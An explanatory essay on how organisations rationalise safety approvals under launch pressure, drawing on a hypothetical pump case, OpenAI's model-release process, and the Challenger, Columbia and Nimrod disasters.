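# How organisations justify safety approvals under pressure to launch

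## Safety sign-offs and how their conflict with a launch date is hidden

A safety sign-off is a recorded decision by an authorised person that a system is safe enough for its next stage of use. Space agencies sign off a spacecraft before launch, regulators sign off an aircraft type before airlines carry passengers in it, and AI companies sign off a model before they release it to the public. Testing never removes all risk, so whoever signs off must judge whether the evidence is good enough.

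Organisations often decide whether a system is safe after making a launch commitment, a promise about date, price, features or customers that would be damaging to break. If the safety evidence then arrives late or looks bad, they may have to break the promise or lower their standard of evidence. Research on approvals that ended in disaster suggests that many of the people who signed did not feel this conflict sharply, because they believed that the system was safe and that the evidence had persuaded them of it. Scholars disagree about how often this is the true explanation, and how often the people in charge knew the risk and took it.

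### One unfinished test

Suppose a company writes the software for hospital infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a vein at a set rate. In January its sales director promised a group of hospitals that a new version would go live on Monday 1 June. The company's rules require it to run a 300-hour endurance test on forty pumps and find the cause of every fault. The test started late, so when the release team meets on the Friday before launch, the pumps have run for only 180 hours. The test will finish on Wednesday, two days after the launch date. At hour 150 one pump restarted by itself, and nobody yet knows why.

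The team talks for an hour. An engineer points out that most faults in earlier tests appeared in the first hundred hours. Someone recalls that a pump with the current version once restarted on a ward. A nurse noticed within a minute, and the patient was not harmed. The team signs, and the minutes list the remaining 120 hours of testing as a "follow-up item".

Everything that anyone said at that meeting may be true. Even so, at least four different things could have happened in the room.

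The team may have used sound judgement under uncertainty. In that case, it considered how a restart could harm a patient, found that an alarm covers the danger, and weighed this against more days on an old version with a known dosing error. It would have signed on the same evidence without a launch date. The outcome is a poor guide to whether the decision was sound or reckless, since either kind can turn out well or badly.

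The company may instead have had a good reason to revise its standard. For example, the 300-hour requirement might have been set for an older battery, and engineers might have shown in March that 150 hours was enough for the new one. In that case, one would expect a technical argument that someone outside the release team had checked, a new rule that covered every product, and a change dated well before this test ran late.

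Rationalisation means finding reasons for an approval that the commitment had already made likely, while believing that those reasons decided it. On this reading, the remark about the first hundred hours is accurate, but nobody would have looked for it if the test had finished on time. If the fault had come at hour 20, the approval would have been justified with a different remark.

A knowing override is an approval given by someone who knows that the safety evidence falls short. For example, the head of product tells a colleague that the restart worries her, but that they will have to take the chance because missing the date would lose the contract.

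A private message admitting that the launch date decided the approval would be strong evidence of an override. Sound judgement and rationalisation are much harder to separate, because in both cases the people are sincere and the minutes look reasonable. It helps to know whether anyone wrote down, before the results came in, which result would stop the launch, and whether the team questioned the good news as hard as the bad. The best evidence is probably a comparison across decisions, since an outsider often cannot tell from a single approval. If the same people insist on the full 300 hours of testing in quiet months but find them dispensable before every launch, the date is partly driving their decisions.

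### What hides the conflict

Much of the vocabulary for rationalisation comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 with a known fault in its booster seals. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) has whole chapters on the normalisation of deviance, the culture of production and structural secrecy. Vaughan condensed the argument in 1998 in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*.

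Production pressure is the influence of schedule, cost and competition on people who also judge safety. Vaughan argues that it affects engineers and managers alike, and that it narrows the options that come to mind before anyone starts to deliberate. At the pump company, nobody has to defend the launch date because nobody proposes moving it.

Normalisation of deviance is the process by which people come to accept a departure from a standard because nothing bad has followed. Vaughan describes it as a cycle. Engineers see an anomaly and treat it as a raised risk. They analyse it, find it tolerable and record it as acceptable, then judge the next anomaly against that record. Each step is small and defensible, and nobody has to approve the total departure from the original standard. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, help sustain the cycle. People can take a near miss,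 like the restart on the ward, as a warning or as proof that the safeguards work. Experimenters have tested which interpretation people prefer.

Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy for the way division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. Specialists write in language that outsiders cannot follow, and executive summaries leave things out by design. Rules that send every document to everyone can make the problem worse, since nobody reads them all. Vaughan found that senior reviewers at NASA questioned aggressively but could challenge only what the working engineers had shown them. The pump company's chief executive might see one line, "endurance: on track, one follow-up item", and have no reason to ask about hour 150.

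The burden of proof is reversed when objectors must prove danger, where approvers once had to prove safety. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) traces this reversal to production pressure. As safety checks come to look like friction, the need to justify a decision gradually shifts to whoever wants to wait. The reversal matters most when evidence is thin. If a pump restarts and nobody can explain why, the restart proves neither that the pump is dangerous nor that it is safe, so whoever carries the burden of proof loses the argument.

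Ethical fading is the process by which people lose sight of the moral side of a choice and come to see it as a business or technical matter. The psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick introduced the term in 2004, and the Prindle Institute (2017) quotes their description of a decision whose "moral colors" fade into "bleached hues". In *Ethical Fading*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) argued that the process is driven by self-deception, which lets people act in their own interest while believing that they have kept to their principles. They named four things that make self-deception easier: euphemism, the slippery slope of successive small decisions, errors about what caused what, and the limits of how people see themselves. "Follow-up item", for example, is a euphemism that turns a question about patients into one about task tracking. Tenbrunsel and Messick thought that ethics training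 would do little good while it ignored these four, since people who do not see a moral question will not apply the training to it.

Ziva Kunda, a psychologist then at Princeton, proposed a mechanism for self-deception in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which reviewed experiments on people who had a stake in the answer. Someone who wants a particular conclusion searches memory for facts and rules that would support it, without noticing that a different wish would have turned up different ones. The search feels like an honest inquiry, an effect that Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier researchers, calls an "illusion of objectivity". But people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. Ten failed pumps out of forty would probably have stopped even a very motivated team, but with a single restart, the wish to launch could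 still influence the team's judgement.

Kunda also describes experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of which used a simulated murder trial. Volunteers who learned that they would have to justify their views reasoned with less bias, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. These experiments cannot show whether the same is true of engineers. If it is, a review board that questions a team after the team has read its own results would be too late to change how the team interpreted them.

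Formal procedures can also drift away from the work they describe. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed that organisations adopt many procedures because the outside world expects them. Having these procedures makes an organisation look responsible and protects it from charges of negligence, whether or not they do anything useful. Close inspection would expose gaps between procedure and daily practice, so organisations inspect lightly and rely on what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith". At the pump company, every box on the sign-off form is initialled, which reassures everyone who did not attend the meeting. Meyer and Rowan were writing about organisations in general, and they expected the gap to be smaller where the demands of technical production shape the organisation, so it is unclear how far their theory applies to an engineering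 review.

Barkett and colleagues cite a systematic review of thirty-three studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found evidence of normalised deviance in every sector. This is good reason to think that the mechanisms are common, but weak evidence of how often they lead to harm. Researchers depend on records, and the fullest records come from inquiries into disasters. A company in which the same pressures ended in a sensible delay leaves much less to study. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that this limitation applies to their own cases, which they chose for the quality of the documentation.

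### The amoral calculator

An older and simpler rival explanation is that managers see the risk, compare it with the cost of delay and accept it. Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" explanation, a term taken from work by Kagan and Scholz in 1984. The theory was originally about law-breaking, and held that a firm under competitive pressure breaks a rule unless the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Applied to sign-offs, the theory is that approvers know the evidence falls short but approve anyway because they consider the launch worth the risk.

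Some famous cases seem to fit the theory that organisations weigh the costs and benefits of misconduct. In a 1967 case study, the criminologist Gilbert Geis quoted executives in the American heavy electrical equipment industry who said they had known their price-fixing was illegal. At Ford, an internal memo on the Pinto car compared the cost of a redesign with the expected deaths, valued at $200,000 each. Wider surveys give the theory less support. Vaughan cites a study of seventeen cases of misconduct by public bodies that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Codreanu (2026), in *Ethical Fading as Systemic Vulnerability*, goes further and writes that ethical failures in complex organisations rarely begin with a single deliberate wrong. That is a reviewer's generalisation from the literature, and nobody has the sample of ordinary decisions needed to confirm it.

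The two accounts lead one to expect different things in the files and from the witness stand.

| | Knowing override | Rationalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Memos before the decision | Private messages show more worry than the official file; someone may have priced the harm against the delay | Private and official papers give the same technical reasons; the date appears as background, if at all |
| Meetings | Managers keep objectors away or keep their warnings out of the minutes | Objectors speak under the usual rules, and others hear a weak case |
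| Later testimony | Witnesses deny knowledge that documents show they had, or admit it under pressure | Witnesses repeat the reasons they gave at the time and seem surprised by the harm |

Testimony deserves the least weight of the three. In remarks published by the University of Notre Dame, Tenbrunsel says that people wrongly predict they will behave ethically and later wrongly believe that they did. Witnesses may therefore be sincerely mistaken about their own motives, and any who are lying have every reason to sound sincere. Vaughan adds that interviewees often cannot name the organisational forces that acted on them, so she prefers records from the time of the decision.

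Someone who knowingly trades safety for a launch date can take care not to write it down, so the absence of an incriminating memo is only mild evidence of innocence. Vaughan's argument about NASA has stronger support. She worked from an archive of more than 200,000 documents, including routine engineering sheets and problem reports that nobody would have thought to write for show. She concluded that the Challenger disaster came from mistake, not misconduct, but she also wrote that the social setting of a decision "can and does produce amoral calculation".

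The accounts are also hard to separate. The executives Geis studied knew they were breaking the law, but they were following the customs of their industry and did not think of themselves as doing anything deviant. Because people can knowingly break a rule without feeling guilty, it is more informative to establish what the approvers of a sign-off knew about the gap in the evidence than whether they felt guilty about it. People involved in the same sign-off may also differ. The head of product may have known exactly what she was doing, while the engineers convinced themselves that the approval was justified.

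The right remedy depends on why people made the decision. Heavier penalties should deter someone who weighs the consequences of breaking a rule. Vaughan points out that they cannot deter people who do not think they are breaking one, and she recommends changing the goals, reporting lines and outside scrutiny that shaped the decision.

### How an AI company approves a release

AI companies have built their own form of sign-off based on a safety framework, which is a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a useful example because it has described its process in several documents. These are the company's own accounts of how it designed the process, and a particular release may have gone differently.

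A model needs more than one approval. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with separate protections for each. The evidence for an external release starts with tests. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, staff run evaluations before deployment and compare the scores with preset levels that correspond to tiers of danger. In the top tier for cyber offence, for instance, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

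The company then makes the threshold determination, deciding whether a model has reached a capability level named in its safety framework. OpenAI says that some evaluations can rule a level out but that none can show by itself that a model has reached it, so staff also consider expert attempts to break the model, outside consultations and the quality of the tests. The result is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Such judgement is hard to avoid with a new technology, but questions like this leave the most room for motivated reasoning, because a capable person could write a respectable case for either answer.

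One OpenAI practice, by contrast, keeps the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. The company says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule the possibility out, even without direct evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a case from August 2026, when preliminary tests could not rule out that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" cyber level. OpenAI continued testing but paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

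Once staff have settled the level, they judge whether the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. If they do not, the framework bars deployment until the company adds more. If they do, OpenAI writes a justification, which must include foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. This document resembles a safety case, a term from older industries for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The conditions can help an outsider tell judgement from rationalisation, because the approvers must say in advance what would change their minds. How much they help depends on when the approvers write them and whether anyone outside the company can read them. The public does get the system card, the safety report that an AI company publishes with a model.

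The recommendation comes from the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of staff from across OpenAI. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) says that the group evaluates risk levels and safeguards and advises the leadership. The executives then decide. When OpenAI set up this arrangement in December 2023, Entrepreneur reported that the board could overrule them. Since May 2024, a board committee on safety and security has overseen major releases. OpenAI says the committee can delay a release until its concerns are resolved. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* says that the committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model released in 2024.

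The launch date can affect this process at several points. It limits how long the tests run and puts pressure on the threshold determination and on the executives, who make the decision and answer for the company's promises to customers and investors. The board committee is the obvious check, but when OpenAI (2024) announced its first members, they included the chief executive, Sam Altman. The membership has since changed. Barkett and colleagues object to the whole arrangement because the companies write the safety policies, run the tests and enforce the results on themselves. They identify a conflict of interest but do not show that it decides any given release, and in the Astra pause the same process slowed the company down.

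The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the staff who assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In August the company said it was rewriting its main safety framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. Much of the framework dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

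## Challenger: flying with a known seal fault

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Burning gas had leaked through a joint in the right booster rocket after the rubber seals inside it failed. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known for years that hot gas was damaging such seals, and several Thiokol engineers had argued against the launch the night before. A Presidential Commission chaired by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, investigated the accident and reported in 1986. Most of the evidence below comes from its inquiry, including sworn testimony from the people who took part in the decision.

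Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings closed the gap where one case met the next. The primary ring was supposed to hold back the gas, and the secondary ring was its backup. A layer of putty shielded both from the heat, and nobody expected hot gas to touch either one.

### How the damage became acceptable

The first warning came in 1977, before the shuttle had flown, when Thiokol filled a case with water under high pressure. The joint opened slightly when it should have tightened, which loosened its grip on the O-rings. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this mattered, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, thought it could be catastrophic. One of them, Leon Ray, recommended a redesign that year and drafted a memo in 1979 that called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply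 to it. At this stage NASA engineers criticised the joint and Thiokol defended it, the opposite of the positions they took in 1986.

Once flights began, the Commission traced the following steps.

| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring on the second flight | Left the damage out of the headquarters review before the next flight |
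| December 1982 | Tests showed that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened | Reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded rings in two joints on the tenth flight | Approved the next flight while accepting that some erosion might recur |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed primary rings on the coldest launch to date, at 53°F (12°C) | Accepted Thiokol's view that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable" |
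| June 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed on an April flight, and gas had eroded its backup | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| December 1985 | The fault remained unsolved | Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system |

NASA headquarters granted the waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the shuttle's sixth flight. Two NASA officials told the Commission's staff that this was done to let the flight go ahead, but Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, denied any connection. Several managers, including Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, doubted that the reclassification meant much. They believed that the backup seal would still work unless the parts fit together unusually badly, although the official entry for the joint contained no such qualification.

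In 1984 Thiokol supported the argument for flying with a calculation that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory ring with 0.095 inches missing had held its pressure, which left a margin of about 5%. More importantly, managers now had a permitted amount of damage for a part that was never meant to suffer any. The nozzle ring that failed to seal in April 1985 had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Mulloy explained to the Commission that the calculation had assumed the ring would seal.

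NASA blamed that failure on a leak test too weak to reveal a bad seal, and raised the test pressure. But the higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty, giving hot gas a path to the O-rings. Mulloy acknowledged in testimony that he had known this and been concerned about it.

This sequence closely fits Vaughan's account of the normalisation of deviance. The Commission found that later reviews often dismissed erosion because it was "within the data base" of earlier flights.

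Structural secrecy also helps explain what happened. In February 1985 an 18-page Marshall briefing mentioned that cold had made leakage more likely, but the one-page version that reached headquarters did not mention temperature. Headquarters did, however, receive a history of the damage from Thiokol and Marshall in August 1985, along with advice that flying was safe while work on a repair continued. The Commission judged that this briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

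In December, people who were still trying to solve the problem asked to have it closed. When asked why he had proposed closing it, the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell testified, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy testified that the staff who ran the system had made the entry by mistake. As a result, nobody raised the launch constraint at Challenger's readiness review.

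### The teleconference of 27 January

NASA called off a launch on 27 January because of crosswinds and set a new time of 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch, after a colder night. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol's plant in Utah, gathered his engineers, and at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time the company telephoned Marshall managers with its concerns. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, took this as advice to delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed study, and testified that it was his decision not to take the matter to Aldrich.

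A larger call began at 8:45 p.m., linking Utah with Marshall in Alabama and the launch site in Florida. The following account comes from the Commission's chronology and hearings.

Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to move into the gap in time. The joint had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition. In Thiokol's bench tests, an O-ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it had lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes. Boisjoly also described the soot from the 53°F launch, which was blacker and more extensive than on any other flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which they had flown.

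NASA's side challenged the reasoning. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F, so temperature might not be the cause. Others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he had no data to do so. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, for his view. Kilminster would not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

Mulloy replied that nothing in the presentation changed the established case for flying with one effective seal. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He complained that the limit might delay the launch until April, though he later could not remember when he said this and doubted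 that anyone in Utah had heard it.

At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, but they took thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive present, said they needed to make a management decision. The engineer Arnold Thompson sketched the joint again for the executives, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Boisjoly testified that he and Thompson gave up when they saw they were not getting through to the executives. According to Boisjoly, Mason then asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four executives, including Mason, Lund and Kilminster, made the final decision. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

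When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch, which he later signed and faxed to NASA. Thiokol now said that the effect of cold was a concern but that the data were inconclusive. The executives had agreed to go ahead on the grounds that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary ring was in position and would seal if the primary ring did not.

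Both reasons were weak. The erosion margin applied to a ring that had sealed, but the engineers feared a cold ring would not seal in time. The second relied on the backup seal, which NASA had officially stopped counting on in 1982. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz during the break. He understood that the booster was qualified only down to 40°F and asked how NASA could accept a launch below that. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was still about 55°F. McDonald testified that he told them he would not want to defend the decision before a board of inquiry.

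Around midnight Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to discuss the ships that would recover the spent boosters, but did not mention the seals. Aldrich and three other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Commission noted, in a chapter on what it called NASA's silent safety programme, that nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the teleconference. The joint that failed was at about 31°F (−1°C) at launch.

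### Two calculations from the flight record

NASA's point about the 75°F flight was true but misleading. Engineers had found damage in the joints between booster cases on seven earlier flights, with joint temperatures at launch of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Taken alone, these flights show damage in both mild and warm weather and no obvious pattern. The Commission found that managers had compared only the damaged flights, and it repeated the comparison with all 24 flights.

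| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 100% |

If temperature had no effect and the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 24, the chance that all four of the coldest flights were damaged would be 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 1 in 300.

The Commission's count includes one warm flight whose boosters sank at sea, so nobody could inspect them. It leaves out the nozzle joints, which often suffered damage in warm weather. With those joints included, the Commission's flight table shows damage on ten of the 20 warm flights and all four cold ones, a much weaker contrast between warm and cold.

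All four cold flights came after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure on the joints between cases, which by itself made damage more likely. But among the 15 flights after that change, damage was still more common in the cold. It occurred in these joints on all four colder flights and two of the eleven warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 90 times. NASA and Thiokol already had records that gave them strong reason to suspect cold as a cause.

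Even so, the table did not prove that a seal would fail at 31°F. Challenger's joint was 22 degrees colder than any that had flown, and all four earlier cold flights had returned safely. Normally this uncertainty would have been a reason to wait, but that night the burden of proof was reversed. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified. He added that he had not noticed the change until several days later.

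A second calculation concerns Mulloy's 24 successful flights. Let *p* be the chance of losing the shuttle on any one flight, assumed constant. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴, which equals 0.05 when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 0.117. At any higher loss rate, 24 safe flights in a row would occur less than one time in twenty. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the record was compatible with a loss rate of up to about 12%, or slightly more than one flight in nine.

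The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the Commission's report, that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The record of 24 flights without a loss could barely distinguish between these estimates. Such a record had a 79% chance of occurring if the engineers were right and an almost 100% chance if the managers were right. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure at 95% confidence from the record alone. It eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles.

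Feynman found the managers' other grounds for their figure weak. NASA had argued in one document that the chance of success was necessarily close to 1 because the shuttle carried people. But the range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. After allowing for early design errors and for special care with parts, Feynman thought a failure rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be possible for each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel rockets.

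He also objected to the claim that, because erosion had reached only a third of the depth needed to make an O-ring fail, the O-rings had a "safety factor of three". An O-ring was not supposed to erode at all. He wrote that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

Engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers. For the shuttle's main engines, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, while Marshall's engineers estimated 1 in 300. Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, without choosing between them. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to protect its funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers.

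### Did the managers know that the evidence fell short?

According to Barkett and colleagues, Vaughan argues that the engineers and managers who authorised the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe.

Evidence from the years before the accident supports this reading well. From testimony and letters written at the time, the Commission concluded that the booster managers believed they had ample margin to fly with eroded rings. Some of the people who opposed the launch had helped build the case for flying. McDonald had signed the December 1985 letter requesting that NASA close the erosion problem. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with continued flights as long as conditions stayed within past experience. In his July 1985 memo, he warned that a failed joint could kill the crew, but he asked for a dedicated repair team and did not call for a halt to flights.

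Boisjoly and McDonald, by contrast, testified that Thiokol's engineers gave clear advice on the final night and its managers overrode it. The Commission largely agreed, finding that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against the views of its engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer". NASA had estimated the booster contract at $800 million when it chose Thiokol in 1973, and Boisjoly had warned the company in July 1985 that NASA might turn to a competitor if the seals were not fixed. Mason told the Commission's staff that the NASA managers' remarks had made little difference to his thinking.

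The managers knew that their engineers objected. It is harder to establish whether they also knew that the evidence for safety was inadequate, which would make this a knowing override. The contract does not settle the question, because wanting to please a customer could have led them to deceive themselves about the evidence just as easily as to take a risk they recognised.

The managers scrutinised Boisjoly's evidence more strictly than their own, which suggests motivated reasoning. They pressed him for numbers he did not have, yet Mulloy relied on two tests at 30°F that used a ring in a laboratory device, not in a real joint. The coldest test he knew of that combined the ring with its putty was at 40°F, and technicians had smoothed the putty beforehand.

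The best evidence for an override is that Mulloy telephoned Aldrich near midnight about recovering parachutes but did not mention a two-hour argument about whether the booster would work. Mulloy testified that the seals were a matter for his own level of management and that the participants had resolved it. At 5 a.m. he told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, about the discussion, but Lucas was outside the chain of officials who approved the launch. The Commission saw a wider tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems internally. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the centre, the Commission's view was that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous, a wording that is consistent with both explanations.

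On balance, rationalisation seems the better explanation for Mulloy and Hardy, who were defending a position they had held for years. The case is much less clear for the four Thiokol executives. They had supported a recommendation against launching earlier that evening, then reversed it after a half-hour private discussion, with no new test results. Mason testified that the discussion had brought out something missed earlier, that a ring still sealed with a large piece cut out of it. This might have persuaded them, or it might have given them a respectable reason for a decision they already felt obliged to make. Their testimony cannot settle the question, because they gave it after seven people had died.

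At least one part of NASA kept its standards under schedule pressure. Feynman examined the shuttle's flight software and found no gradual decline in its standards. A separate group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and investigated the origin of every error it found. The software engineers were under pressure too, because managers had recently suggested cutting these tests to save money. The comparison is informal, but it suggests that independent testers whose job is to find faults can protect standards from schedule pressure.

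### Columbia and the limits of reform

NASA redesigned the booster joint and reorganised its safety staff before it resumed flights in 1988. On 1 February 2003 it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, and another crew of seven. Insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing, which let in hot gas on re-entry. Foam had also struck shuttles on earlier flights, and they had returned safely.

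The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a "pattern of acceptance" had spread through NASA, whose staff tolerated foam damage without adequate engineering reasons. It also faulted the programme's safety staff for not speaking up. Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's conclusion that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". The board listed schedule pressure among the organisational causes and noted many parallels with Challenger.

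These parallels are slightly weaker evidence for Vaughan's theory than they appear. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, notes that she largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that presents history as a cause of the accident, so the chapter is not an independent test of her ideas. But NASA's own records showed that managers approved flight after flight even though foam strikes had caused damage that the design did not allow.

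The reforms therefore fixed the joint but not the process by which NASA had come to accept damage to it. They may still have prevented other accidents, since we cannot tell from two losses how many dangerous launches NASA stopped in between. The board expected the effect of its own recommendations to fade. It predicted that the memory of Columbia would keep people careful for a while, but that they would then become less vigilant, as they had before.

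## Nimrod: a safety case that assumed the aircraft was safe

Nimrod XV230, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over southern Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft type the year before. The people who compiled it listed the hazard that probably destroyed XV230 but never assessed it properly, and the ministry rated the hazard tolerable.

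Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, investigated the loss of the aircraft for two years at the request of the Defence Secretary. Most of the evidence below comes from his official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss.

### A hot pipe beside the fuel

According to Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, the crew of Nimrod XV230 received two warnings of fire and smoke almost together, within 90 seconds of finishing mid-air refuelling. Within two minutes a crew member reported flames behind the engines on the right-hand side. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first fire warning a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage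 that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it, so an RAF Board of Inquiry worked from photographs and recovered recordings. It concluded that fuel had probably collected in a bay next to one of the tanks, where a duct carrying very hot air ignited it. Haddon-Cave agreed and thought the most likely source of the fuel was an overflow during refuelling.

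The danger had built up over twenty years. The manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added another in about 1979 and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. British Aerospace later became part of BAE Systems, which the ministry hired to write most of the safety case. BAE therefore knew the aircraft well, but it was also judging its predecessors' designs.

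### Three organisations and one unfinished analysis

BAE began the work in 2001, and in September 2002 new regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. BAE carried out the first two phases and handed them over in 2004. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third and finished in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was supposed to advise the ministry independently throughout.

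According to the Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" in the work it delivered. The fatal hazard, H73, was in both groups. For many of the hazards in these groups, BAE offered only a vague recommendation of further work.

At the handover meetings, BAE gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task and they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that the company "deliberately did not disclose" how many hazards remained open or unclassified. Years later, in his speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

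QinetiQ could have exposed the gap, but it sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting. It later signed off BAE's work, in breach of the relevant regulations, without reading any of BAE's reports.

The ministry's project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case, with too little supervision. The team did not read BAE's reports carefully before it too signed off. When it then assessed how serious the remaining hazards were, it rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. On paper, three organisations had now examined the aircraft, but QinetiQ and the ministry had both approved BAE's analysis without properly checking it.

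Structural secrecy, in which nobody hides anything, explains only part of this, because Haddon-Cave found that BAE hid the scale of the unfinished work. The concealment succeeded only because the customer and its adviser did not check the work. Haddon-Cave criticised both for failing to read the reports, which suggests that a careful reader would have found the gaps.

### The pressure to save money

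The Nimrod was already in service, so nobody faced a launch date like NASA's. Haddon-Cave writes that BAE rushed the safety case and cut corners, but in his summary he does not link the haste or the handovers to a particular deadline or payment. In his 2017 speech he said the safety case cost several hundred thousand pounds, without linking the money to any meeting.

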